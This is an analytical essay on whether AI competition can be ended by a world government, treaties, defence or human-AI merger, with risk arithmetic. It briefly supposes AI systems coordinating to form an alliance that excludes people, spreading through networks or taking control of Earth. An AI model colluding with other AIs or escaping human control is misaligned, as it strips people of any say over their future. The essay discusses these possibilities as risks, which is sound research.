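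A more hopeful possibility is that aligned AI solves the problem for its successors. Each generation would help to design and test the next, and might do this better than people could. But if every generation has a 1 percent chance of letting through a dangerous successor, the chance of getting through 500 generations without one is less than 1 percent. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10 percent and halves with each generation, there is an 81 percent chance that no generation ever fails, even though the risk is above 1 percent in each of the first four. The reliability of the first aligned systems therefore matters less than whether their ability to check successors improves faster than the successors become harder to check.

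Competition makes this more difficult. A developer's trustworthy AI can check the developer's own next model, but not a rival's secret one. If each of ten developers has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given generation, the chance that at least one fails is almost 10 percent. The harm then depends on whether nine safe systems can contain one unsafe system. If they can, as Boudry expects for feral AI, having many developers might even be an advantage. If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer.

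Solving alignment in this sense would not remove the competitive disadvantage that Carlsmith describes in *Can goodness compete?*, because an AI that perfectly shares its owner's refusal to exploit anyone will forgo whatever it could have gained through exploitation.

### Whether restraint stays costly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the danger to fall. As people grow richer, they value additional consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more for safety. The hazard rate might then rise while societies are poor and fall once they are rich. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve and have found it in models of pollution.

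In their model, a planner chooses how much of the consumption that technology makes possible to give up for safety. In a simple case, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard rate, while halving the share of possible consumption that people enjoy cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. If technology doubles and people use all of it, they become twice as rich and face twice the danger. If they use only two thirds, they are still a third richer, and the hazard rate is 11 percent lower than before. If they cut the share by a third again with each doubling, then after ten doublings they are giving up most of the possible consumption, but they are still almost 18 times as rich as at the start and face less than a third of the original danger.

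The model has one planner, but a multipolar world has several. Suppose a rival state uses all of its technology through the same ten doublings. It becomes 1,024 times as rich, and the careful state, which started out equal, ends up with less than 2 percent of the rival's consumption. A careful state that expects this may stop being careful, even though its citizens would prefer safety to further riches. Wealth does increase the demand for safety, but competition can prevent people from acting on it.

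Careful developers may also be at less of a disadvantage in the future if better tools are developed for testing AI or for proving to a rival that they have slowed down. Customers already reward some kinds of safety. The premise that competition discourages caution is therefore most plausible for precautions that are expensive, that protect mainly outsiders, and that rivals can skip without anyone noticing.

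Safety can also improve steadily but too slowly. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example where protective tools and policies improve at a rate that doesn't depend on the rest of technology. In a scaled-down version, the hazard rate at time *t* is 0.1 × *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, the total hazard over all time is 0.2 and the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, the hazard rate still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the total is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. A race that speeds up AI without speeding up safety work moves the world from the first case towards the second.

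### Whether competition ends by itself

Competition often ends when one side wins. Bostrom considers a general war over resources between agents that care about play, love and art and agents that care only about multiplying. He expects both kinds to ally with whoever is useful, so the sides would be mixed. If advanced minds could inspect one another and bind themselves permanently to an alliance, coalitions would offer terms to attract members during the war. Some agents that care about more than multiplying might join the winning side on good terms, and their allies could never betray them afterwards. The war would then have ended the competition and left something of value. Bostrom considers this a wasteful and risky detour, because it requires a war that might kill everyone, and notes that the resulting alliance would be a kind of singleton.

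Selection might also settle down once technology stops changing, because there would be no more transitions to new generations of AI to survive, and people would have centuries to study the systems they had. But, as Assadi pointed out, a standstill would also give whatever spreads best time to displace everything else, even if it did so slowly. Any risk that stays constant over time would also remain.

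These possibilities weaken the claim that competition will continue by default, but none is a safe solution. They depend on a war going well or on the most competitive practices turning out to be good.

### Patient competitors

A different reply accepts that competition will continue but denies that it must destroy what people value. Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, predicts that altruistic values will have more influence in the future than they do now. Suppose one agent wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of itself. If the first starts making people happy at once, the second will take most of the resources. The first therefore has a strong reason to gather resources just as fast and spend them on happiness later. Anyone who cares about the distant future should behave in much the same way for now, whatever they want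 in the end, so natural selection will do little to favour agents that care only about themselves.

On this view, selection favors patience, because patient investors reinvest more and end up with a larger share of the wealth. In an earlier example, a fund paid 1 percent of its wealth to its human owners each year while its rival reinvested everything. After five centuries, the fund held less than 1 percent of the total. If its owners had been willing to leave their money in the fund for that long, it would still have held half.

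Christiano argues that past evolution is a poor guide here because animals do not plan backwards from a distant goal. An animal that helps others usually does so immediately and is immediately worse off for it. Parents also cannot reliably pass on their values, but the makers of an AI might be able to.

Tomasik (2013) points out in *The Future of Darwinism* that Carl Shulman made a similar argument about the settlement of space in 2012. Hanson's slower settlers fell behind because they stayed at each star to build cities. They could instead have launched their seeds as early as anyone else and left some settlers behind to build. The seeds would only need to carry instructions to create something worthwhile once the frontier had moved on. If these instructions slowed the seeds by one part in a trillion, they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over a journey of 10 billion light-years.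 If settlers could keep spreading forever, even that lag would eventually decide the race, but the expansion of space limits the region they can reach, so the race would end before the lag mattered.

Tomasik thinks altruism could plausibly survive in this way, but expects it to remain a minority value. Companies and states also plan ahead, mostly for less altruistic ends. Much of today's kindness comes from emotions that were never part of a long-term strategy, and competition could remove them. Tomasik expects powerful agents to keep doing favours for one another because they benefit from it, but it is less clear whether anyone would still care about those with nothing to offer in return.

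Tomasik also doubts that patience gives altruists much of an edge. A selfish person who expects to live for a billion years has as much reason as any altruist to think about the distant future. Caring about events a million years away also seems unlikely to help anyone displace a rich company that plans well for the next ten. If control of advanced AI turns out to be what matters, wealthy and selfish people will invest in it too. Tomasik is generally wary of theoretical arguments for dramatic change, and guesses that the future mix of selfish and altruistic power will look something like the mix among today's elites. *Should we expect the future to be good* is similarly cautious about Christiano's argument. It concludes that nobody has a principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good, because so many unknown factors will interact to produce it.

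Altruists' patience also has to last. If 1 percent of patient altruists give up waiting or come to value competition for its own sake each century, only 37 percent are left after a hundred centuries. In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson predicts that our descendants will simply value having more descendants. Such agents wouldn't have this problem, since they never have to postpone what they want. Copying values reliably would reduce the loss, but some competitors may not care whether their successors share their values, and Carlsmith notes that they would save the resources others use to ensure that theirs do.

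Carlsmith's locusts are the extreme case. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn all of it to travel 1 percent faster to the next one. Patient altruists cannot copy them without destroying the resources they were waiting to use. How much the altruists would lose depends on how much speed the locusts gain and on whether the altruists can defend what they have settled. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk guessed that ignoring the locusts altogether would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value, a serious but partial loss, and more if attackers have the advantage in space.

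The argument is much less reassuring for people who are alive during the competition. Owners who wait five centuries for their income will die before they receive it, unless human lifespans become much longer. Christiano accepts that selection will eventually replace preferences about what happens to oneself with preferences about the long run. Even if patient agents win and create a future full of happiness, it could come after centuries in which nobody could spare resources for happiness.

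Patient agents also would not make the competition safer. To keep up with their least scrupulous rivals, they would have to build new AI as quickly and arm themselves as heavily, and each generation of AI would bring the same risk of accident or war. Patience therefore addresses the fear of value erosion much better than the fear that a competitor will eventually destroy everyone.

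## What could end the competition

Patient competitors may keep their values through a long contest, but they don't make it shorter or safer. Assadi names three conditions that could end it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defence becoming much easier than attack. None of these guarantees a future that people have chosen. For example, a world government could ban a profitable but harmful practice, but it could also overlook the practice or allow it for the profits.

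How long competition must be restrained depends on the danger. A ten-year agreement might get developers through one risky generation of AI. Value erosion can resume whenever the competition does, so preventing it takes either a permanent arrangement or a series of temporary ones without long gaps. Powers might, for example, keep to a treaty for two centuries, until better defences made it unnecessary.

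### A single authority

Bostrom argued in 2004 that if competition leads by default to a world of joyless workers or unconscious machines, only a singleton (a single decision-maker at the highest level) could prevent it. A ban on such minds would come too late, because some people alive today would already give up all leisure to multiply. The singleton would have to change the incentives instead, and could do so by taxing minds that do nothing but work and subsidising minds that also enjoy music and friendship. Minds that only work could still exist, and everyone might benefit from their output, provided they did not crowd out the others.

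Bostrom doubts that a free market would achieve this without a government. A million people might all want joyful minds to exist in the distant future, but each can see that their own contribution would make almost no difference, so they spend their money on other things.

A country that introduced the tax alone would fall behind. For example, half its economy might belong to tireless workers, whose wealth would grow by 10 percent a year without the tax, and half to minds with other interests, whose wealth would grow by 6 percent. The tax and subsidy would bring both to 8 percent, so neither group would displace the other. But a neighbouring country with only tireless workers would grow by 10 percent. If the two economies started out equal, the one with the tax would be 16 percent of the other's size after a century and less than 3 percent after two. Selection would therefore continue between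 countries after it had stopped within one. A singleton has no neighbours, so it could keep the tax indefinitely.

Bostrom claims that only a singleton could do this, but he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton. Assadi would call some such alliances strong coordination. But the argument gives little weight to defence. If nobody could invade the shrinking country, its people could go on living as they wished, though with almost no influence over the rest of the world.

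### How a world government could arise

Countries might create a world government by consent. Existing global bodies mostly lack the power to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from those it believes are seeking weapons, but it cannot use force against them. Assadi suggests that such bodies would become a world government if they gained the power to enforce their decisions directly.

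The push could also come from a movement that does not exist yet. Someone in the year 600 wondering which state might come to rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam. Disasters can also help, and Bostrom observes in *What is a Singleton?* that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

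Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, partly because human societies have grown from small bands into states and international institutions. Assadi describes the same trend but points out that no state has ever ruled the whole world. The trend also may not continue that far, because states often grew or joined together to fight other states, and a union of all humanity would have no outside enemy to unite against.

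Conquest becomes easier if one country's economy grows much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 percent, roughly the present share of China or the United States, to perhaps 95 percent. The comparison supports a smaller rise, to about 76 percent, because Britain's economy grew by a factor of about 17 relative to the rest of the world's. Several countries, or several developers with similar AI systems, might also speed up at nearly the same time, in which case none would pull far ahead.

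Wealth alone may not determine whether one power can dominate the others. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it aims at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. If only one country learned to block nuclear missiles, it might be able to conquer the world without being richer than its rivals. But any attempt to unite the world by force would carry a high risk of the kind of war that a singleton is supposed to prevent.

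Even a very durable world government might not last long enough. A million years is only about a thousandth of the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable. Once people settled other stars, the government would also have to govern colonies too distant to supervise. Bostrom proposes giving every settler a fundamental desire to obey a few basic laws, including a law to pass this desire on to any descendants. A world government could delay settlement until it knew how to do this reliably.

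### Lock-in and the danger of a bad singleton

Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions are secure against change for a very long time. Assadi, citing *AGI and Lock-In* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman (2022), explains that AI could produce lock-in if AI systems did most of the work, made the most important decisions and enforced the law, all according to goals that some group of people had once chosen. The error correction and resets that could preserve one AI system's values would then preserve a whole society's.

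Bostrom describes a similar safeguard for individual minds, called a safety pact. Before changing itself, a mind could give a trusted copy the power to undo the change. If the copy judged that the original would not have approved of the result, it would restore the original.

These methods would protect bad values as well as good ones. If one country today adopts a ruinous economic system, its rivals may overtake it, its people may leave, and foreign ideas or examples may inspire reform. Bostrom warns that none of this would help under a bad singleton, because there would be no other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a worldwide totalitarian government could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make it more stable, since its rulers could forbid all change instead of having to work out which changes were dangerous to them.

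A singleton could also do great harm without being a tyranny, by locking in mistaken values. A world government that had locked in the respectable opinions of 1700 would have kept slavery. Similarly, restoring an AI system's earlier goals makes sense if the goals have drifted, but not if they changed because the system or its owners learned something. A good singleton might reduce the danger of locking in mistakes by letting regions live under different laws and learn from one another.

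Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends partly on how dangerous competition is. Suppose a singleton would remove the danger from competition but has a one-in-five chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If competition brings a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per century, the singleton is safer only over periods longer than about 22 centuries. If the chance is 10 percent per century, that threshold falls to just over two centuries. The comparison treats permanent tyranny as a catastrophe on a par with extinction, and nobody knows the true odds of either.

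These figures also leave out the option of waiting. People who form a singleton later may know how to design a safer one, and nobody can undo a bad one. This favours delay unless the competition is very dangerous in the meantime.

Bostrom tries to soften the choice by describing a minimal singleton, such as a machine that enforces a few rules and otherwise leaves people alone. Its rules might cover only the copying of AI systems or the settlement of space. But an authority able to find and stop every forbidden AI project could do much more. A minimal singleton would stay minimal only if its constitution or the machine's goals prevented it from expanding.

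### Agreements among many powers

People sometimes solve problems of this kind without a government. In a case studied by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey worked out in the 1970s how to avoid overfishing by limiting the number of licences and dividing the water into numbered spots, far enough apart that boats did not interfere with one another. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and moved one spot along every day, so everyone had a turn at the best places over the year. Assadi explains that the fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves. Farmers in Switzerland and Japan have managed common land without the state for centuries. Countries have also cooperated successfully to limit the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

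The fishers of Alanya had advantages that AI developers lack. A fisher who found another boat in their assigned spot knew at once that someone had cheated, and one day of cheating did not give anyone control of the harbour. An AI developer could break an agreement inside a data centre that its rivals never see, and might gain a lead large enough to make the agreement irrelevant.

The political scientist James Fearon identified two reasons even rational opponents may fail to reach a bargain that would benefit both: private information and the difficulty of making binding commitments. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If both know that the larger state has a 60 percent chance of winning, it can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war, and the smaller state can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives the larger state between 50 and 70 is better for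 both than fighting. But if private information leads each to believe it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 60 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

Even if the two states agree on the odds, the smaller one may not trust the larger one to keep its word. Handing over 60 percent of the land might raise the larger state's chance of winning a later war to 90 percent. The smaller state could then expect nothing from fighting (10 − 10 = 0), so the larger one could demand the rest. The smaller state is therefore better off fighting now, while it can still expect 30.

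Both problems could spoil an agreement to slow down AI. One developer may say it has paused but keep training in secret. A rival that really pauses may then fall so far behind that the cheater has nothing to fear from breaking the agreement openly.

### Machines that keep promises

Technology might help rivals verify each other's private information. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A state might one day use one to show that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack without revealing where its weapons were, and a developer might use one to show that it had kept to a limit on training without revealing its methods. Reliable lie detectors would help leaders prove that they meant what they said. But Assadi cautions that technology might improve deception instead, and that nobody should be very confident about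 whether it will help verification or deception more.

To make promises binding, each party could deposit money that it would lose by breaking the agreement. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed this for climate treaties. The deposit must be large if cheats are hard to catch. Suppose a developer would gain $50 billion by cheating undetected and nothing if inspectors caught it. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, a deposit of just over $50 billion is enough to deter the developer. If they catch one in ten, the deposit must be more than $450 billion. No deposit would deter a developer that expected to dominate the world afterwards and take the money back.

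Rivals might also work together to build "treaty bots", Bostrom and Shulman's term for machines that enforce agreements. The parties would have to trust that none of them had tampered with the machines, and a programming competition shows how hard it could be to establish that trust.

The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks harmless to expert readers. In 2015, its organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative on a challenge based on an imaginary disarmament treaty. Under the treaty, inspectors measure each object a state offers for dismantling, and software compares the measurements with those of a trusted object. To protect military secrets, the software reports only whether the object is a nuclear weapon. Contestants had to write software that worked properly in tests but later accepted fakes, so that a state could get credit for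 dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program changed the number of bytes it analysed during an inspection, which made it accept an object containing very little fissile material.

A stricter programming language might have blocked this trick. But even if mathematicians can prove that a program meets its specification, one party may have misunderstood what the specification allows. The party with the best programmers, or the best AI, would have an advantage in hiding and finding such loopholes.

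Some writers expect advanced AI systems to overcome these problems by showing one another their code and altering themselves so that they cannot break a promise. Assadi is not convinced, because if future systems resemble today's, their behaviour will depend on enormous collections of numbers that may be almost as hard to interpret as a brain. Nobody knows whether they could redesign themselves to be easier to read. Easy coordination among AI systems would also be dangerous, because they could form an alliance that excluded people, which would end the competition but leave humanity with no say in its future.

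### Wanting less, or wanting the same things

Agreements are easier to reach if the parties have less to fight over. Greater wealth makes conquest more rewarding, but it also makes people more satisfied with what they have. Assadi cites work by Ben Garfinkel suggesting that the second effect is stronger.

For example, suppose each doubling of wealth above subsistence adds one unit of satisfaction, and ruin reduces a ruler's satisfaction to zero. A ruler ten doublings above subsistence could gain an eleventh by conquering an equally rich neighbour, but war would be worthwhile only if the chance of ruin were below about 9 percent. At twenty doublings, the chance would have to be below about 5 percent.

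This depends on a fact about human psychology that may not last. If, as Hanson predicts, selection favours agents that simply want as many copies of themselves as possible, their appetite for resources may never diminish. Competition could then weaken one of the forces that might have ended it, which is another reason to reach agreements early.

People might also come to want the same things. Some political quarrels are disagreements about facts, such as whether a policy reduces poverty, and better social science could settle them. If there are objective moral truths, people might discover them as they discovered the laws of physics. Even if there are none, careful reflection might lead most people to similar values. Assadi presents these as possibilities, and each depends on a large assumption about ethics or human nature. Moral progress would not bring agreement among competitors with no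 interest in ethics.

### The proposals of November and December 2026

Two leading AI companies have publicly begun to explore an agreement of this kind. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed shared limits based on a measure called perplexity. Developers would commit not to pass a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

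Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as someone choosing among eight equally likely ones, so lower scores are better. Researchers often use its logarithm, which they call the loss.

A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, set out the principles that the limits on how far AI may exceed people should evolve, and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the post argues that shared rules would keep cautious companies from being left behind. But the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not.

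Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh on an opening offer, since negotiators often agree on principles before specific numbers, but rivals have little reason to rely on a rule with no numerical limit, inspector or penalty.

Publishing the scores helps with the problem of private information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate. Two close rivals have now revealed figures that companies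 usually keep secret, but outsiders still have to take the figures on trust, and disclosure does not bind either company to slow down.

Kaplan considers loss a useful research tool but a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures a model after its initial training on text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. A limit on loss would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, and it would be easy to game. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, much as fishers who agree to limit the number of boats may buy bigger nets.

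*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, estimates that among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so two years of advances would take nearly four. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to these companies, especially since a cap would give them a reason to put more effort into methods it doesn't restrict.

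Halving the pace of AI progress could still be valuable if safety research did not slow too. It would not end the competition, and OpenAI does not propose to. OpenAI credits commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. Its proposal would limit one way of competing, as the fishers of Alanya did when they gave up choosing where to fish.

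Governments could supply the inspectors and penalties that the companies' proposals lack. Constantin also reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. One chief executive's speech is far from a treaty, and states would also face the problems Fearon describes. A government might expose military secrets by admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres, but refusing them would give its rivals reason to suspect it of violating the standards.

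### Communities that can ignore their rivals

If defence were easy enough, nobody would need an agreement. Some hunter-gatherers survived the spread of farming because farmers could not reach them. Assadi suggests the example of the Andamanese, an Indian Ocean island people, some of whom still live by foraging. Distance protected them until other people developed better ships. A community that relies on a defensive advantage therefore has to worry about inventions it does not control.

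The expansion of the universe may eventually provide a more durable kind of isolation. In tens of billions of years, groups of galaxies will be permanently out of one another's reach. Any civilization that still had its territory and its values could then live however it liked. But this would come long after the Earth had become uninhabitable, and the civilization would first have to compete successfully without losing those values.

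A defensive advantage on Earth would have to come from weapons or other technology. Nuclear weapons already give a small state like North Korea some ability to resist a much richer one. But weapons that deter invasion also protect a government from outsiders who might help its victims, and if every community owned such weapons, a single accident could cause a disaster.

Security against invasion would also leave some competition in place. The Andamanese kept their islands while farmers took the continents. If unclaimed territory goes to whoever arrives first, as in Hanson's model of space settlement, a secure community keeps its home but may lose nearly everything beyond it. A strong border offers little protection against an engineered disease or an AI system that spreads through computer networks. A defensive advantage could therefore prevent some value erosion and still leave everyone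 exposed to extinction, unless it covered those threats too.

### Merging instead of competing

Living things have sometimes stopped competing by becoming parts of one individual. Genes that once copied themselves separately came together in chromosomes, and single cells joined to form bodies. Complex cells came from the merger of two ancient microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. Once the parts can reproduce only together, a part generally gains little by harming the rest.

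The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have proposed that humans and AI could form such an individual. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary of their work from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists early signs: AI already influences people's choice of partners and careers, people train AI that then shapes their behaviour, and they increasingly depend on it for memory and decisions. Hochberg says this change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many earlier mergers produced stable forms of life even though the parts lost some independence.

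Dependence alone would not be enough. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, explains that the combination of human and AI would have to reproduce as a unit and pass on its traits. For instance, institutions might ensure that every child received an AI system derived from the ones their parents used. Families with more successful combinations would then leave more descendants like themselves. This would happen slowly, over human generations.

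Companies could provide a faster route. Businesses vary and compete today, but they do not usually reproduce. If an AI system contained all of a company's routines, knowledge and decision-making methods, someone could copy the system to a new city, where it would recruit new staff and run a very similar company. Markets would then select among combinations of AI and people, and Rainey expects the people who kept their jobs to be those who complied with the AI's routines.

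A merger of this kind might leave humans in a subordinate position. When the two microbes merged, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the complex cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI serves as the centre of information. Humans would then be uncomfortably close to the position of the mitochondrion. As Rainey points out, having created AI would not protect them from this, because selection on the merged entity does not depend on where its parts came from.

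Merging humans with AI would not necessarily end the competition either. Cells in a body mostly cooperate, but animals still compete with one another. If many combinations of humans and AI formed, they would compete as companies and countries do now. Only a merger that included everyone would stop this, and it would amount to a singleton. Parts of a merged whole can also escape. Tasmanian devils suffer from a cancer that began in one animal's cells and now spreads from devil to devil as a separate lineage. A merged humanity would need some way to keep an AI component from doing the same.

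### How likely it is that nothing ends the competition

Assadi uses the three conditions to calculate a minimum probability of an evolutionary future. If such a future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

The table works this out for five imaginary people.

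| What the person believes | No world government | No strong coordination | No defensive advantage | Minimum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each condition is fairly doubtful | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 21% |
| What prevents a world government also hinders coordination | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 28% |
| The same, but a world that nobody has conquered is probably easy to defend | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 17% |
| Each condition is likely if the earlier ones fail | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.9% |
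| A world government is almost certain | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8% |

To get below 1 percent, a person must either be nearly certain that one condition will hold or think that each has a chance of almost 80 percent even if the others fail. Assadi wants to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility, and the calculation does this well, but it gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

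The middle rows show why the conditions should not be estimated separately. Mistrust between states would obstruct both a world government and a treaty, so if one is absent, the other is less likely too. Strong defences make conquest harder, so if nobody has united the world by force, that is some evidence that defences are strong.

The conditions must also last. Someone who thinks a world government has a 30 percent chance of forming, but only a 50 percent chance of lasting if it does, would use 0.85 in the first column instead of 0.7. That raises the minimum in the first row from 21 to about 26 percent. But humanity might die out or lose power to AI before competition determines the future. If the chance of this is 20 percent, the original 21 percent falls to about 17 percent.

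All these figures depend on the assumption that an evolutionary future follows whenever the three conditions are absent. It could be wrong, because competition could happen to lead somewhere the dominant actors would have accepted. Millidge's argument that competition can favour kindness and loyalty makes such an outcome more plausible, at least while the competitors remain roughly equal and keep dealing with one another. Constant technological change could also keep any one way of life from displacing the others.

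The assumption also treats each condition as either present or absent, although weaker versions might be enough in combination. In the earlier example, the country that taxed its tireless workers grew by 8 percent a year and its neighbour by 10, so after a century it was 16 percent of its neighbour's size. If other countries with the same tax imposed tariffs that cut the neighbour's growth to 9 percent, the decline to 16 percent would take two centuries. If the tariffs cut its growth to 8 percent, the decline would stop, without a world government or the neighbour's consent. This would work only while the countries with the tax bought enough from the neighbour for their tariffs to slow its growth, so they would have to act before they had fallen far behind.

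The 21 percent estimate therefore depends on the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain to follow when all three conditions are absent. If the chance of that is only 80 percent, the estimate falls to about 17 percent. This is still not the probability of an existential catastrophe. If half of all evolutionary futures were drastically and permanently worse than what people could have achieved, the chance of catastrophe by this route would be at least 8 percent.

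## What a lasting danger does to the case for reducing risk

*High risk, low reward* argues that the usual inference, that a catastrophe is more important to prevent if it is likely, is often wrong for existential risk. If the danger is high and lasting, humanity will probably not survive for long whatever anyone does now, so getting through this century gains less than it seems to. Thorstad is arguing against the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk have astronomical value because they protect an immense future. Other critics reject the ethics behind this thesis, such as the idea that a world with more happy people is better. Thorstad accepts such ideas for the sake of argument and concentrates on the arithmetic.

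### What one more century is worth

Thorstad starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value happens after extinction. Since the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, the expected value of the future is

V = *v*[(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + …].

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *r* gives the same sum without its first term. Subtracting that from the original leaves *r*V = *v*(1 − *r*), so

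V = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only 4*v*, or four centuries like this one, while at 0.1 percent it is worth 999*v*.

Suppose an intervention cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves all later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. If humanity survives, it gets this century, worth *v*, and a future worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, for a total of *v*/*r*. The cut is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

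The value of cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on how high the risk is. Cutting it by a tenth is worth 0.1*v* whether it falls from 20 to 18 percent or from 1 to 0.9 percent. The first cut is more likely to save humanity, but humanity could then expect a much shorter future. Even removing this century's risk altogether is worth no more than *v*, the value of one century. A century of life for everyone is still an enormous good, and Thorstad allows that work on existential risk may be quite valuable. But an action that cut the risk by one trillionth would be worth a trillionth of a century, and lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

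One might object that later centuries could be far better than this one. If the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the first and the hundredth a hundred times as much, cutting risk by a tenth is worth 0.5*v* when the risk is 20 percent per century and 50*v* when it is 0.2 percent. If value instead grows with the square of the century's number, the same cut is worth 4.5*v* and about 50,000*v*. Growth therefore raises the value of reducing risk far more for optimists about risk than for pessimists, who do not expect humanity to reach the best centuries.

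### Short and long periods of danger

The result changes if the danger is going to end. In Thorstad's model of the time of perils, the risk is *r* for the first *N* centuries and then falls for ever to a lower level, *r*ₗ. The safe future that follows is worth V_SAFE = *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ, by the same formula as before. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is now worth

*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^N] + *r*(1 − *r*)^(N−1) · *f* · V_SAFE.

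The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries, and it never exceeds *v*. The second term is the gain afterwards, where *fr* is how much the cut raises the chance of surviving this century, (1 − *r*)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and V_SAFE is the value of the future after them.

Thorstad works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk during the dangerous period is 20 percent per century:

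| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* | 0.1*v* |

The cut is worth much more than 0.1*v* only if the danger is short and the later risk is very low. Even if the danger lasts just two centuries and the risk then falls from 20 percent to 1 percent, the cut is worth only 1.6*v*.

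People who expect a single dangerous period can meet both conditions fairly easily. If the danger is concentrated in one century and the risk in each later century is 0.1 percent, cutting the dangerous century's risk by a tenth is worth about 2*v* if that risk is 2 percent and about 20*v* if it is 20 percent. In that case, the ordinary view is right that a greater danger is a stronger reason to act.

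Someone who thinks AI is dangerous because competition persists cannot simply assume a short time of perils, since their reasons for expecting high risk in this century are also reasons to expect it in the next. They could consistently believe that competition explains the present danger and that a treaty or a world government will end it within two centuries. But they would need evidence that a treaty or government will do this, separate from their evidence of the danger.

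Thorstad considers several reasons to expect safety and finds them inconclusive. One is that humanity may become more united. Some countries already contain more than 5 percent of the world's people, so uniting the world would make their governments responsible for at most twenty times as many people. Thorstad infers that unity could make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to them, but cutting the risk from 20 to 0.1 percent means reducing it two-hundredfold. This argument underrates unity if rivalry is a cause of the danger. Two states may both care deeply about the risk and still race because each fears the other. Uniting them would remove that reason to hurry, though nobody knows whether it would reduce the risk two-hundredfold.

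Another reason to expect risk to fall is that richer societies will spend more on safety, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue. Thorstad replied to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner that safety is a global public good, so each country would rather leave the spending to others. Settling space might also reduce risk. It would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take control of the Earth.

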